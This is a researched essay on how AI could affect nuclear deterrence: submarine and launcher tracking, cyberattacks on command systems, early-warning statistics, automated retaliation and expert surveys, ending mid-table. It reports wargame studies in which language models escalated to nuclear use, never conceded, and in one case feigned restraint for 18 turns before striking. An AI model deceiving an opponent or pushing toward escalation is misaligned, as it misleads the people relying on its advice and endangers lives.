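To prevent retaliation, an attacker could destroy the other side's weapons, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down any missiles launched in response. It would probably have to do all three, and quickly. Land-based missiles take roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and a government that sees them coming can fire its own before they land, a practice called launch on warning. Pimpale (2026) notes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that missiles launched from submarines on a flattened path could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes. That would give the victim less time to respond, but the attacker would still have to hit every kind of target almost at once.

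Missile silos are easy to find because they never move, and they are no longer very hard to destroy. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press report in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief, that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. At the 2017 rate, if each warhead succeeds or fails independently, firing two at each of 200 silos would leave two silos standing on average, and firing three at each would have about an 82 per cent chance of destroying them all. This improvement came from better navigation and guidance and owes little to modern AI, which matters more against hidden weapons.

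### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, the ocean distorts it, and shipping makes the background noisier every year. AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, including sonar, detectors that pick up the magnetism of a steel hull, and satellites that scan for wakes. It could also steer underwater drones.

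The main obstacle to finding submarines is the size of the ocean. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that American submarines can reach targets in Russia from almost 300 million square kilometres of sea. Suppose a drone aircraft carried a magnetic sensor with a range of 5 kilometres, compared with a few hundred metres for conventional ones. Flying at 120 kilometres an hour, it would sweep a strip 10 kilometres wide and cover about 29,000 square kilometres a day. Scanning the whole area daily would take about 10,000 of these aircraft, flying continuously, or 100,000 underwater drones moving at a tenth of the speed. Fetter and Sankaran compare these fleets to all the commercial airliners in flight and all the ships at sea.

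Even a daily scan wouldn't be enough to track a submarine. One moving at 5 knots could be anywhere within 220 kilometres of where it was a day earlier, an area of about 150,000 square kilometres. Because a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, a magnetic sensor a thousand times more sensitive detects it only ten times as far away.

Pimpale is more hopeful about satellites. He argues that a large constellation could detect submarine wakes with radar and, in clear weather, find submarines down to 200 metres with lasers. Fetter and Sankaran disagree about the wakes. A shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, but a radar satellite could probably detect them only by focusing on a spot where its operators already expected a submarine. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves. Missile submarines have good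 reason to stay slow and deep, so Fetter and Sankaran are more convincing on this point. Even Pimpale thinks that satellites would give only brief glimpses and that underwater drones would have to do the tracking. But however good its software, a drone would need its own nuclear reactor to keep up with a nuclear-powered submarine for months.

The victim can also make its submarines harder to find by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, jamming sensors, or releasing hundreds of cheap magnetic decoys for each real boat.

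Lieber and Press write that the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during parts of the Cold War. Soviet boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. Russian and Chinese submarines still tend to operate closer to home than American ones, in a smaller area that is easier to search but also easier to defend. Winter-Levy thinks that even at its best the United States could not have carried out a splendid first strike. He also cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory weapons for at least 20 years.

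### Eight submarines

Suppose a state has eight submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance of destroying all eight is 0.9 to the power of eight, or about 43 per cent, so the chance that at least one survives is about 57 per cent. The table gives the chance that at least one survives for other fleet sizes and attacker success rates.

| Submarines at sea | 90% chance against each | 99% against each | 99.9% against each |
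|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 57% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 81% | 15% | 1.6% |

Even a 90 per cent chance of destroying a submarine is hard to achieve. The attacker has to find, track and hit it, so a 97 per cent success rate at each step gives only 91 per cent overall. Winter-Levy says that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single survivor may be enough to make the attack catastrophic for the attacker. Britain, which always has one submarine on patrol, is in the top row of the table, and its whole deterrent could depend on whether that submarine survives.

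Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each submarine's fate is independent of the others'. This is doubtful, because the attacker would probably use the same sensors and software against all of them. Suppose a single sensing breakthrough has a 90 per cent chance of exposing every submarine and a 10 per cent chance of exposing none, perhaps because the defender has found a countermeasure. Each submarine still has a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, but the chance that at least one survives is now 10 per cent rather than 57 per cent.

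The defender can therefore no longer rely on having many submarines. Doubling the fleet would raise the chance that at least one survives from 57 to 81 per cent if the submarines' fates were independent, but here it would stay at 10 per cent. The shared method also creates a risk for the attacker. All eight submarines would survive one time in ten, compared with about once in 100 million attempts if their fates were independent, and the attacker would then face the full retaliation it was trying to prevent.

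Real cases lie in between. A defender can best protect itself against a breakthrough that threatens many weapons at once by keeping different kinds of weapons. This is partly why the United States keeps silos and bombers as well as submarines, and why Russia and China put missiles on trucks.

### Tracking mobile missiles

Mobile launchers are probably easier for AI to find than submarines are. They move over land, where satellites can see them, and American agencies collect more images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives anyone training an image-recognition system plenty of examples.

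An attacker needs recent information about where a mobile missile launcher is. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after ten minutes and within 30 kilometres after half an hour, which makes the area to bombard nine times as large. In most unclassified models, Winter-Levy says, the attacker covers this area with nuclear warheads, so AI that shortened the delay between locating a launcher and striking it could greatly reduce the number of warheads needed. FPRI's 2020 report *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* argued that major powers were already getting better at destroying moving targets.

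Satellite coverage has been the bottleneck. Cameras in orbit can see the ground only in daylight and through fairly clear skies, about 30 per cent of the time over land. Radar works at night and through cloud, but it used to be very expensive. Fetter and Sankaran describe a 2007 proposal for 21 radar satellites that would have cost 33 to 46 billion dollars, before running costs, and kept a given area in view only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for 5 to 10 million dollars each. Each surveys far less ground per orbit, but Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of small satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

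A person or program must then pick out the launchers. There are so many ordinary vehicles that software that mistakes one for a launcher only once in 10,000 times could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. Filtering by weight or location would help, but the defender can defeat some of the filters. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that looked like an ordinary heavy lorry. Netting over roads, dummy launchers and fake radio transmissions are even cheaper. An MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, concludes that low-cost countermeasures make radar satellites unlikely to seriously threaten mobile missiles.

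One US Air Force experiment suggests how AI might mislead an attacker. Researchers trained a target-recognition program on images of a single missile seen at an angle. When they tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. The test dates from 2021 or earlier, and image recognition has improved since. But an adversary can also cause such errors deliberately, because small changes to an image can fool a classifier even when the adversary knows little about how it works. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) still treats such manipulation as a threat to AI analysis of satellite images.

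### Cutting off the order to fire

Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to weaken retaliation, and the hardest to assess. AI systems are already good at finding weaknesses in software, and nuclear networks have had some serious ones. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the Pentagon discovered an electronic back door in the 1990s that could have let an outsider send launch orders to American missile submarines.

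But American NC3 includes more than 150 separate systems, some old enough to use little digital technology, and an attacker would have to disable a great many of them at once. Some states also have command bunkers 700 metres underground. If communications fail completely, a British submarine commander can open a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. Russia's Perimeter system serves a similar purpose.

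In the best recent test of a large cyberattack on military communications, Russia disabled satellite modems made by Viasat just before invading Ukraine in 2022, hoping to break up Ukrainian command, but Ukraine's forces kept fighting effectively. More than 100 later attacks on satellite systems were cruder. Fetter and Sankaran infer that sophisticated cyberattacks may work only once, when nobody expects them. An attacker also can't rehearse one on the real network without risking discovery, and a discovered rehearsal could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

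Cyberattacks are more plausible as support for a physical strike. In 2007 Israel reportedly blinded Syrian air defences electronically while its aircraft bombed a reactor. Malware that delayed a nuclear-armed state's response by 20 minutes might similarly give missiles time to arrive. Even Pimpale, who thinks a disarming strike may become feasible, doubts that hackers could disable a launch-on-warning system outright, but he expects AI to help them confuse or delay it.

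### Shooting down the surviving missiles

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strike destroys 95 per cent of a force of 300 warheads, leaving 15. If the defences stop 80 per cent of those, three get through on average.

AI could help predict a missile's path, tell warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. But the software would need data on the enemy's decoys, which the enemy can hide or falsify during missile tests. Decoys also cost much less than interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, a possible American system costing around 3.5 trillion dollars over 20 years might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. A state facing a perfect missile shield could still turn to other means of delivery, such as Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is developing.

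Pimpale answers that AI could make missile defence cheap. If a missile costs 1 million dollars and the interceptor to stop it costs 10 million, the defender has to spend more than the attacker. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to 100,000 dollars, stopping a missile would cost less than buying one, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit might become affordable.

Pimpale's own figures don't quite support his conclusion. He forecasts that AI will cut military costs tenfold by the mid-2030s, but his example uses a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor cost the same as the missile, and even that would be hard to achieve. Research and administration make up 49 to 70 per cent of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines. If AI did all this work for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. To reach a tenth,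 manufacturing costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale argues that engineering labour also accounts for much of the price of components, which is plausible, but nobody has yet shown savings on this scale.

### The argument over counterforce

The best-known case that nuclear arsenals are becoming vulnerable predates the recent advances in AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argued that accurate weapons threaten silos, better sensors threaten hidden forces, and arms reductions have left attackers with fewer targets. They concluded that the United States should improve its ability to destroy enemy arsenals and avoid cutting its own arsenal. In their view, the strongest states can still protect their weapons, but weaker ones will struggle to.

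Pimpale extends this case to AI. A country with a large lead in AI could build satellites, drones and interceptors together, faster and more cheaply than its rival could build countermeasures. The rival could not keep up by adding silos, because each new silo would cost more than the weapons needed to destroy it. This is a more serious challenge than any single technology, because it contradicts the expectation that defenders will adapt.

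Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect states to adapt, and point out that many countermeasures need no advanced technology. Their more important argument is that no leader could be confident that a splendid first strike would work, because nobody can test one. A president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons, relying on an AI system to have found every target and trusting that the enemy had not deceived it. They also note that the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union. This precedent is only moderately reassuring, since it involved one country and one set of leaders.

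Other specialists share their doubts. James Fearon, whose theory of war underlies the fear of preventive attack, argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI won't end mutual nuclear vulnerability. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a lot of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence.

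Part of the disagreement is about how much damage a leader would accept, rather than about technology. The dominant view among academics is that a strike destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal is nearly worthless, because the remaining 10 per cent can still devastate the attacker. US policy has long reflected the opposing view, that "damage limitation" is worthwhile because losing two cities is far less bad than losing twenty. Even with an engineering estimate of how many warheads would get through, a political leader would still have to decide whether that number is bearable, and leaders will differ.

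Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that an intelligence explosion lasting only months might leave a rival no time to respond and open a dangerous window. Other states could see a fleet of 100,000 drones coming, but software that extracted more from existing satellite images would leave no visible trace. But even after a technical breakthrough, the attacker's armed forces would need a long time to test new systems and rewrite plans.

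On present evidence, a splendid first strike, one that destroys the target's ability to retaliate, looks infeasible against Russia or the United States and very difficult against China. A state with only a few dozen warheads has more reason to worry, because it can lose fewer and still retaliate.

### Why the fear alone is dangerous

Suppose a government wants 20 warheads to survive any attack. If it expects a tenth of its force to survive, it needs 200. If it comes to expect only a fiftieth because of reports about a rival's AI, it needs 1,000, whether or not the reports are true. The rival will see the 1,000 warheads but not the reason for them, and may decide that it needs more weapons to destroy them. Fear that the United States could find its weapons may explain part of China's nuclear build-up, though no public evidence shows how much of the build-up, if any, is due to AI.

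A bigger arsenal takes years to build. Other precautions are faster and make a crisis more dangerous:

- **Launch on warning:** a government that doubts its missiles would survive has a reason to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack, which makes a false alarm far more dangerous.
- **Dispersal:** submarines put to sea and launchers leave their bases. They are safer there, but a rival may take the movement for preparation to attack, or may strike before they scatter. Launchers that drive faster to avoid detection are also more likely to crash.
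- **Delegated authority:** leaders who fear that an attack will cut them off can let lower-ranking commanders decide to fire. Retaliation becomes more certain, but so does the risk that somebody launches by mistake or without permission.

Ordinary spying can cause the same fear. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a government which finds an intruder in its nuclear networks during a crisis may conclude that a first strike has begun, even if the intruder only wanted information. A state could also exploit the fear by disabling one system and claiming, perhaps falsely, that it can disable the rest.

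The attacker can also be mistaken. Leaders who trusted a program as overconfident as the Air Force's might start a nuclear war expecting to win without retaliation, when most of the targets it had identified were actually ordinary lorries.

It is hard for a state to prove that it lacks a capability, particularly one that would be secret software. It is also hard to promise restraint. Lieber and Press observe that the sensors and precise weapons that threaten nuclear forces are the same ones that modern armies need for conventional war, so the United States will keep improving them regardless. Pimpale suggests a treaty limiting satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but he sees little reason for the leading country to sign it. Lalwani's more modest proposals to 80,000 Hours are that governments check their nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit,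 bring AI experts into nuclear planning, and be careful about describing AI as a wonder weapon that they must be first to build.

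## AI in early warning, crisis advice and launch decisions

A state that plans to launch on warning has only minutes to find out whether an attack is real. In the United States, infrared satellites detect the heat of missile engines, and radars pick up the missiles later in flight. Computers combine the data, officers judge whether they are seeing an attack, advisers give the president a set of options, and the president alone decides. AI could be used in every one of these steps. There is fairly good public evidence that it is used to process data, but the evidence is weaker for steps closer to the president's decision.

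### From the sensor to the president

Detecting launches and merging data from different sensors (fusion) are pattern-recognition problems with more data than people can read, so AI is an obvious tool for both. The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball. Strategic Command runs America's nuclear forces but also does plenty of ordinary data analysis, so it's unclear from the statement whether it uses AI to interpret missile warnings. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, think the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses lower priority as it adopts AI for planning, intelligence and office work. The only nuclear use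 they mention is cybersecurity.

Officers then have to assess whether the signals indicate an attack. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* infers from government documents, contracts and commanders' statements that the US military is building AI into "left of launch" systems, which try to predict a missile launch and prevent it. If so, mistakes in these predictions could be harder to catch than sensor errors. When a Cold War warning system mistook a flock of geese for Soviet bombers, people could wait to see whether any bombers arrived. They can't use the same check on a prediction that an enemy will launch tomorrow, and if the prediction is wrong, a strike to prevent the launch would destroy the evidence of the mistake.

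Claims that militaries use AI to draft nuclear options are mostly conjecture. Scharre and Depp say that the Pentagon used AI to support planning in its recent operations in Iran. In 2024 the head of Strategic Command spoke of AI's potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". Software that ranks nuclear targets would be a small extension of these uses, but neither statement shows that anyone has built it. Tong Zhao, a nuclear specialist at Princeton, says in Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* that major powers already use AI in war games but that its role in real military decisions is uncertain. In Hirsh's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025), Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said that, as far as he could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance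 on AI in NC3.

Several nuclear powers have pledged that humans will make the final decision to launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to hand that decision to AI anyway, and that arms racing and miscalculation are the more likely dangers.

### How much to believe a warning

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the computer was wrong and did not report an attack to his superiors. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, worry that the next person in his position may simply trust the machine, a tendency known as automation bias.

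Bayes' rule gives the chance that a warning is real from three numbers: the chance of an attack as estimated before the warning (the prior), the chance that the system detects a real attack, and the chance that it raises an alarm when there is no attack.

**chance that a warning is real = (prior × detection rate) ÷ (prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)**

Suppose the prior probability of an attack on a given day is 0.1 per cent, and the system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days without one. Over a million such days, the system would detect 990 of the 1,000 attacks and raise 999 false alarms on the other 999,000 days. A warning would therefore be real 990 times out of 1,989, or about 50 per cent of the time. If AI cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent, there would be about 100 false alarms, and a warning would be real about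 91 per cent of the time.

| Chance of attack before the warning | Warning is real, with 0.1% false alarms | Warning is real, with 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 91% |
| 1% | 91% | 99% |

A prior of 0.1 per cent suits a severe crisis. If it applied every day, there would be an attack about every three years. In quiet times the daily chance might be one in ten million, as in the top row, and even the better system's warnings would then be false 999 times in 1,000. This is consistent with the American record, in which none of the many Cold War alarms turned out to be an attack. Petrov reasoned in much the same way when he asked how likely a five-missile attack was in the first place.

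Automation bias could cancel the benefit of fewer false alarms. Suppose officers used to catch 95 per cent of the 999 false alarms and passed on 50. If they trusted the improved system so much that they caught only 40 per cent of its 100 false alarms, they would pass on 60.

Even if AI isn't used in the warning sensors, it can change a leader's prior estimate of the risk of attack. If an intelligence program or a convincing fake video raised that estimate from 0.01 to 1 per cent a day, the probability that the same warning from the older system was real would rise from 9 to 91 per cent. Erin Dumbacher raises a similar concern in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, as summarised by the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg. She points to a fake video from 2022 in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell his people to lay down their arms, and imagines one that persuades a leader that a first strike is coming. She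 wants people to keep control of early warning as well as the decision to fire.

A second sensor helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If a satellite alarm leaves the chance of a real attack at 50 per cent, an equally good radar that detects nothing would lower that chance to about 1 per cent, and one that also raises an alarm would increase it to 99.9 per cent. But if a single AI model interprets the data from both sensors, one mistake could produce both alarms, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence of an attack.

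The 99 per cent figure can come only from tests and simulations, because no country has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack. False-alarm rates are easier to measure, but measuring them takes a long time. If each day counts as one trial, engineers would need about 30,000 days without a false alarm, or 82 years, to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was no higher than 0.01 per cent. Even then, the data would come mostly from peacetime. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the key challenges in making AI safe for nuclear decisions. In a crisis, submarines leave port and missile launchers disperse, so software trained on peacetime data may be least reliable when leaders most want to use it.

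### Language models in simulated crises

Leaders who ask AI for advice in a crisis will want to know whether it tends to recommend escalation. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in fairly simple scenarios. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a strategist at King's College London, ran a longer and more elaborate test. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

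On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received only descriptions of them, without numbers. The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels of escalation.

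| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical (battlefield) weapons | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played only 14 times, counting both sides of the games against itself, so 7 per cent is one case and 14 per cent is two. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

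GPT-5.2's behaviour varied most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its games against the other models. In one of these games, it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign on the nineteenth.

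Many newspapers and websites reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. In Payne's paper, that figure is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert, and King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it in roughly that sense. But Common Dreams also quotes Payne as writing that tactical nuclear weapons were used in almost all the games. The rates in the table imply that 32 of the 42 players used them, so they were used in at least 16 of the 21 games. The headlines may therefore have been close to the truth about nuclear use, even though the 95 per cent figure referred to signalling.

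A more damaging criticism concerns the accidents in which Payne's program, to imitate the confusion of war, replaced a model's chosen action with another. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that these accidents could only make things worse and happened only after a game had passed the nuclear threshold. Of the three all-out wars in the table, Gemini's was deliberate and GPT-5.2's two were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the program changed both to all-out war.

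The scoring may also have discouraged compromise. Every game ended with a winner, in 86 per cent of cases by knockout, so players had little reason to give anything away. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to concede, or that they may see any concession as ruinous for their reputation. Both are possible, but the models may simply have been trying to win a game. Payne also admits that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other differences between the scenarios.

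No people played in the tournament, so we can't tell from it whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been. A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne summarises, compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Zhao suggests that AI may not understand stakes as people do, though a model that knows it is in a game has no real stakes to understand.

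The simulations are a poor guide to what AI would do in command of real weapons, and neither Payne nor Zhao expects it to have such command soon. They are more useful as a warning about relying on AI for advice in a crisis. GPT-5.2 went from passive to ruthless when the scenario included a deadline, so in a real crisis its advice could depend on how a hurried staff officer described the situation. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that AI advice may also push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force.

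### Perimeter and the case for an American "dead hand"

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automated retaliation system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it worked. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was no link, the leaders were presumed dead and the system transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. Russia may still have some version of it.

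Perimeter left the last decision to a person and required both an explosion on home soil and a dead communications link. Sensors are much less likely to falsely detect an explosion than a missile, so Perimeter was probably less exposed to false alarms than a system that fired on warning would be.

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build an automated retaliation system of its own. They argued that hypersonic missiles, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones were shortening the time to respond to an attack. An attack might destroy the command system before the president could act, or force a rushed and bad decision. They reasoned that an enemy would have no reason to attempt such an attack if it knew retaliation was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that the two have since argued that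 America needs such a system more than ever.

Horowitz replies in *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) that speed matters less to a country with a secure second strike. If its submarines will survive an attack, it can find out what happened before it retaliates. Lowther and McGiffin answer that a second strike means a first one has already happened. That is also true of any system that waits for an explosion, as Perimeter did. An automated system could respond before the first explosion only by acting on the warning, and in the example above, the warning would be false between 9 and 50 per cent of the time in a severe crisis.

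Opponents also worry about hackers, opaque software and the lack of training data from real nuclear wars. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. Share prices recovered, but the destruction of a city could not be undone.

A state has a stronger argument for automation if it doubts that its weapons or leaders would survive an attack. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former American officials, treats an automated chain of command as something Russia needs and the United States does not. If AI makes more governments fear that they could not retaliate after a nuclear attack, more of them may conclude that, like Russia, they need one.

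### Threatening a nuclear war that a machine would start

Automation might also help an aggressor. A threat to use nuclear weapons to blackmail a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel may win. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that a leader who handed the launch decision to a computer would be acting similarly.

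Three experiments in Britain tested the idea. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version people control the launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect the NATO attack. British and American intelligence confirm the threat in both versions.

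| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens, 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia carries it out | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (about 39% in both) |
| Support for defying it | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

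In the first experiment, 20 per cent of citizens strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary one. In each version, between 42 and 47 per cent supported using force despite the threat. The scenario included an explicit statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that statement from the later experiments because it might have exaggerated the effect.

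The MPs were more willing to back down from an automated threat even though they thought it no more likely that Russia would carry it out. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that threats work because they are credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about a machine they couldn't bargain with, or that they expected an unprecedented automated threat to give them a better excuse for backing down. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The nine-point difference also amounts to only about ten of the 117 MPs, and each MP read both versions of the scenario, so some may have guessed what the researchers were testing.

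A real government would also have to decide whether the system existed. In the experiment, intelligence agencies confirmed that it did, and Schwartz and Horowitz accept that uncertainty could weaken the effect. The threat would also put Russia in danger. If its sensors wrongly detected a NATO attack on 0.1 per cent of days, a system left on for a month would have about a 3 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Some of that risk would make the threat more effective, since an opponent might back down for fear of an accident. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend that any state make such a threat, and they think the MPs' answers about credibility suggest only a limited incentive to do so.

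### AI and a leader's own judgment

A president can make a terrible decision even with an accurate warning and full control. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that the AI of 2026 could cause this without launching anything, recommending a strike or intending harm. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin works on technology and security.

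They start with weaknesses that have nothing to do with AI. The first is psychic numbing, the failure of feelings to keep up with the number of people suffering. A leader can understand that a million people would die and feel little more than at the thought of a thousand deaths. Attention is also limited. Saving troops or stopping an attack is vivid and immediate, while ruined harvests and starvation on the other side of the world are remote, so the immediate goal can crowd out everything else. Slovic and Lin's earlier work, summarised in The Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions*, calls this the prominence effect and suggests that it probably influenced the decision to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

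Their main evidence comes from experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, which *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports in full. Participants imagined a winnable ground war against Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no more American troops killed. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it to continuing the ground war, and that share fell only to 27.6 per cent when it would kill 2 million.

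When the participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent. The smaller strike, with 100,000 deaths, looked moderate next to one with 2 million. The order and combination of options could therefore affect a decision to use nuclear weapons, even if every number shown is correct. This matters for any software that drafts options and for the human planners who draft them now.

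Slovic and Lin expect AI to add pressure by producing warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can absorb them. In one of their hypothetical cases, an AI system correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official sees the movement as possible preparation for an attack. If the launchers are only dispersing for safety, more accurate AI would not correct the official's mistake. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, claims that AI has brought two nuclear powers close to a clash, but one press account is weak evidence for such a large claim.

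The survey evidence for psychic numbing is stronger than the evidence that AI makes it worse. The experiments described here did not involve AI, and the participants were ordinary citizens answering a hypothetical question, with no advisers and no responsibility for the result. The results may also have other explanations. Someone who has already accepted the killing of 100,000 civilians may have abandoned the moral rule that would have stopped them, and someone who rejects nuclear weapons on principle will refuse at either number. AI could worsen numbing or counteract it. If designed to do so, a program could show a president what 2 million deaths would mean, or list consequences that a frightened adviser had left out.

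Slovic and Lin want institutions that protect leaders from their own worst impulses. American presidents have little of that protection because they have sole authority to order a nuclear launch and, according to the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, the world relies on their minds. Requiring a second official to agree would give someone else a chance to notice that a president was numbed or misled. It would also take time, and a country that launches on warning has only minutes to decide.

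## What surveys of officials and strategists show

Governments act on what their officials believe, even when the officials are wrong. In the 1970s the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that many conflicts come from how leaders perceive their rivals rather than from real clashes of interest. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) extends his argument to AI. Officials who think AI will win wars may rely on it too much, and officials who underrate it may leave their country exposed. Polls of the general public are a poor guide to these beliefs because politicians and citizens can react differently to the same threat, as the experiment with British MPs showed.

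Five surveys carried out between November 2025 and July 2026 collected the views of officials, strategists and other experts on war, nuclear weapons or AI. The questions and respondents differed between surveys, and some of the most striking results are easy to misread.

### Expecting a war and estimating its probability

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveys strategists and forecasters every year about the decade ahead. Its latest survey ran from 14 November to 5 December 2025 (Atlantic Council, *The Global Foresight 2036 survey*, 2026). *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 447 people of 72 nationalities. About half were American, more than a fifth were European and just under a fifth came from the Global South. Roughly three-quarters were men, and a similar proportion were over 50.

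In the survey, 41.2 per cent of respondents expected another world war within ten years, according to interez.sk's *450 „expertov" má predpoveď o roku 2036. Ich názor vás nepoteší*, a Slovak summary of the results. The Council defines a world war as a multifront conflict among great powers.

The 41 per cent is the share of experts who expect a world war, and the table shows that this share is a poor guide to the average probability they assign to one. Suppose people say they expect a war whenever they think it more likely than not. The share would then be zero if every respondent put the chance at 30 per cent, and 100 per cent if they all put it at 55 per cent.

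| What respondents believe | Share who expect war | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
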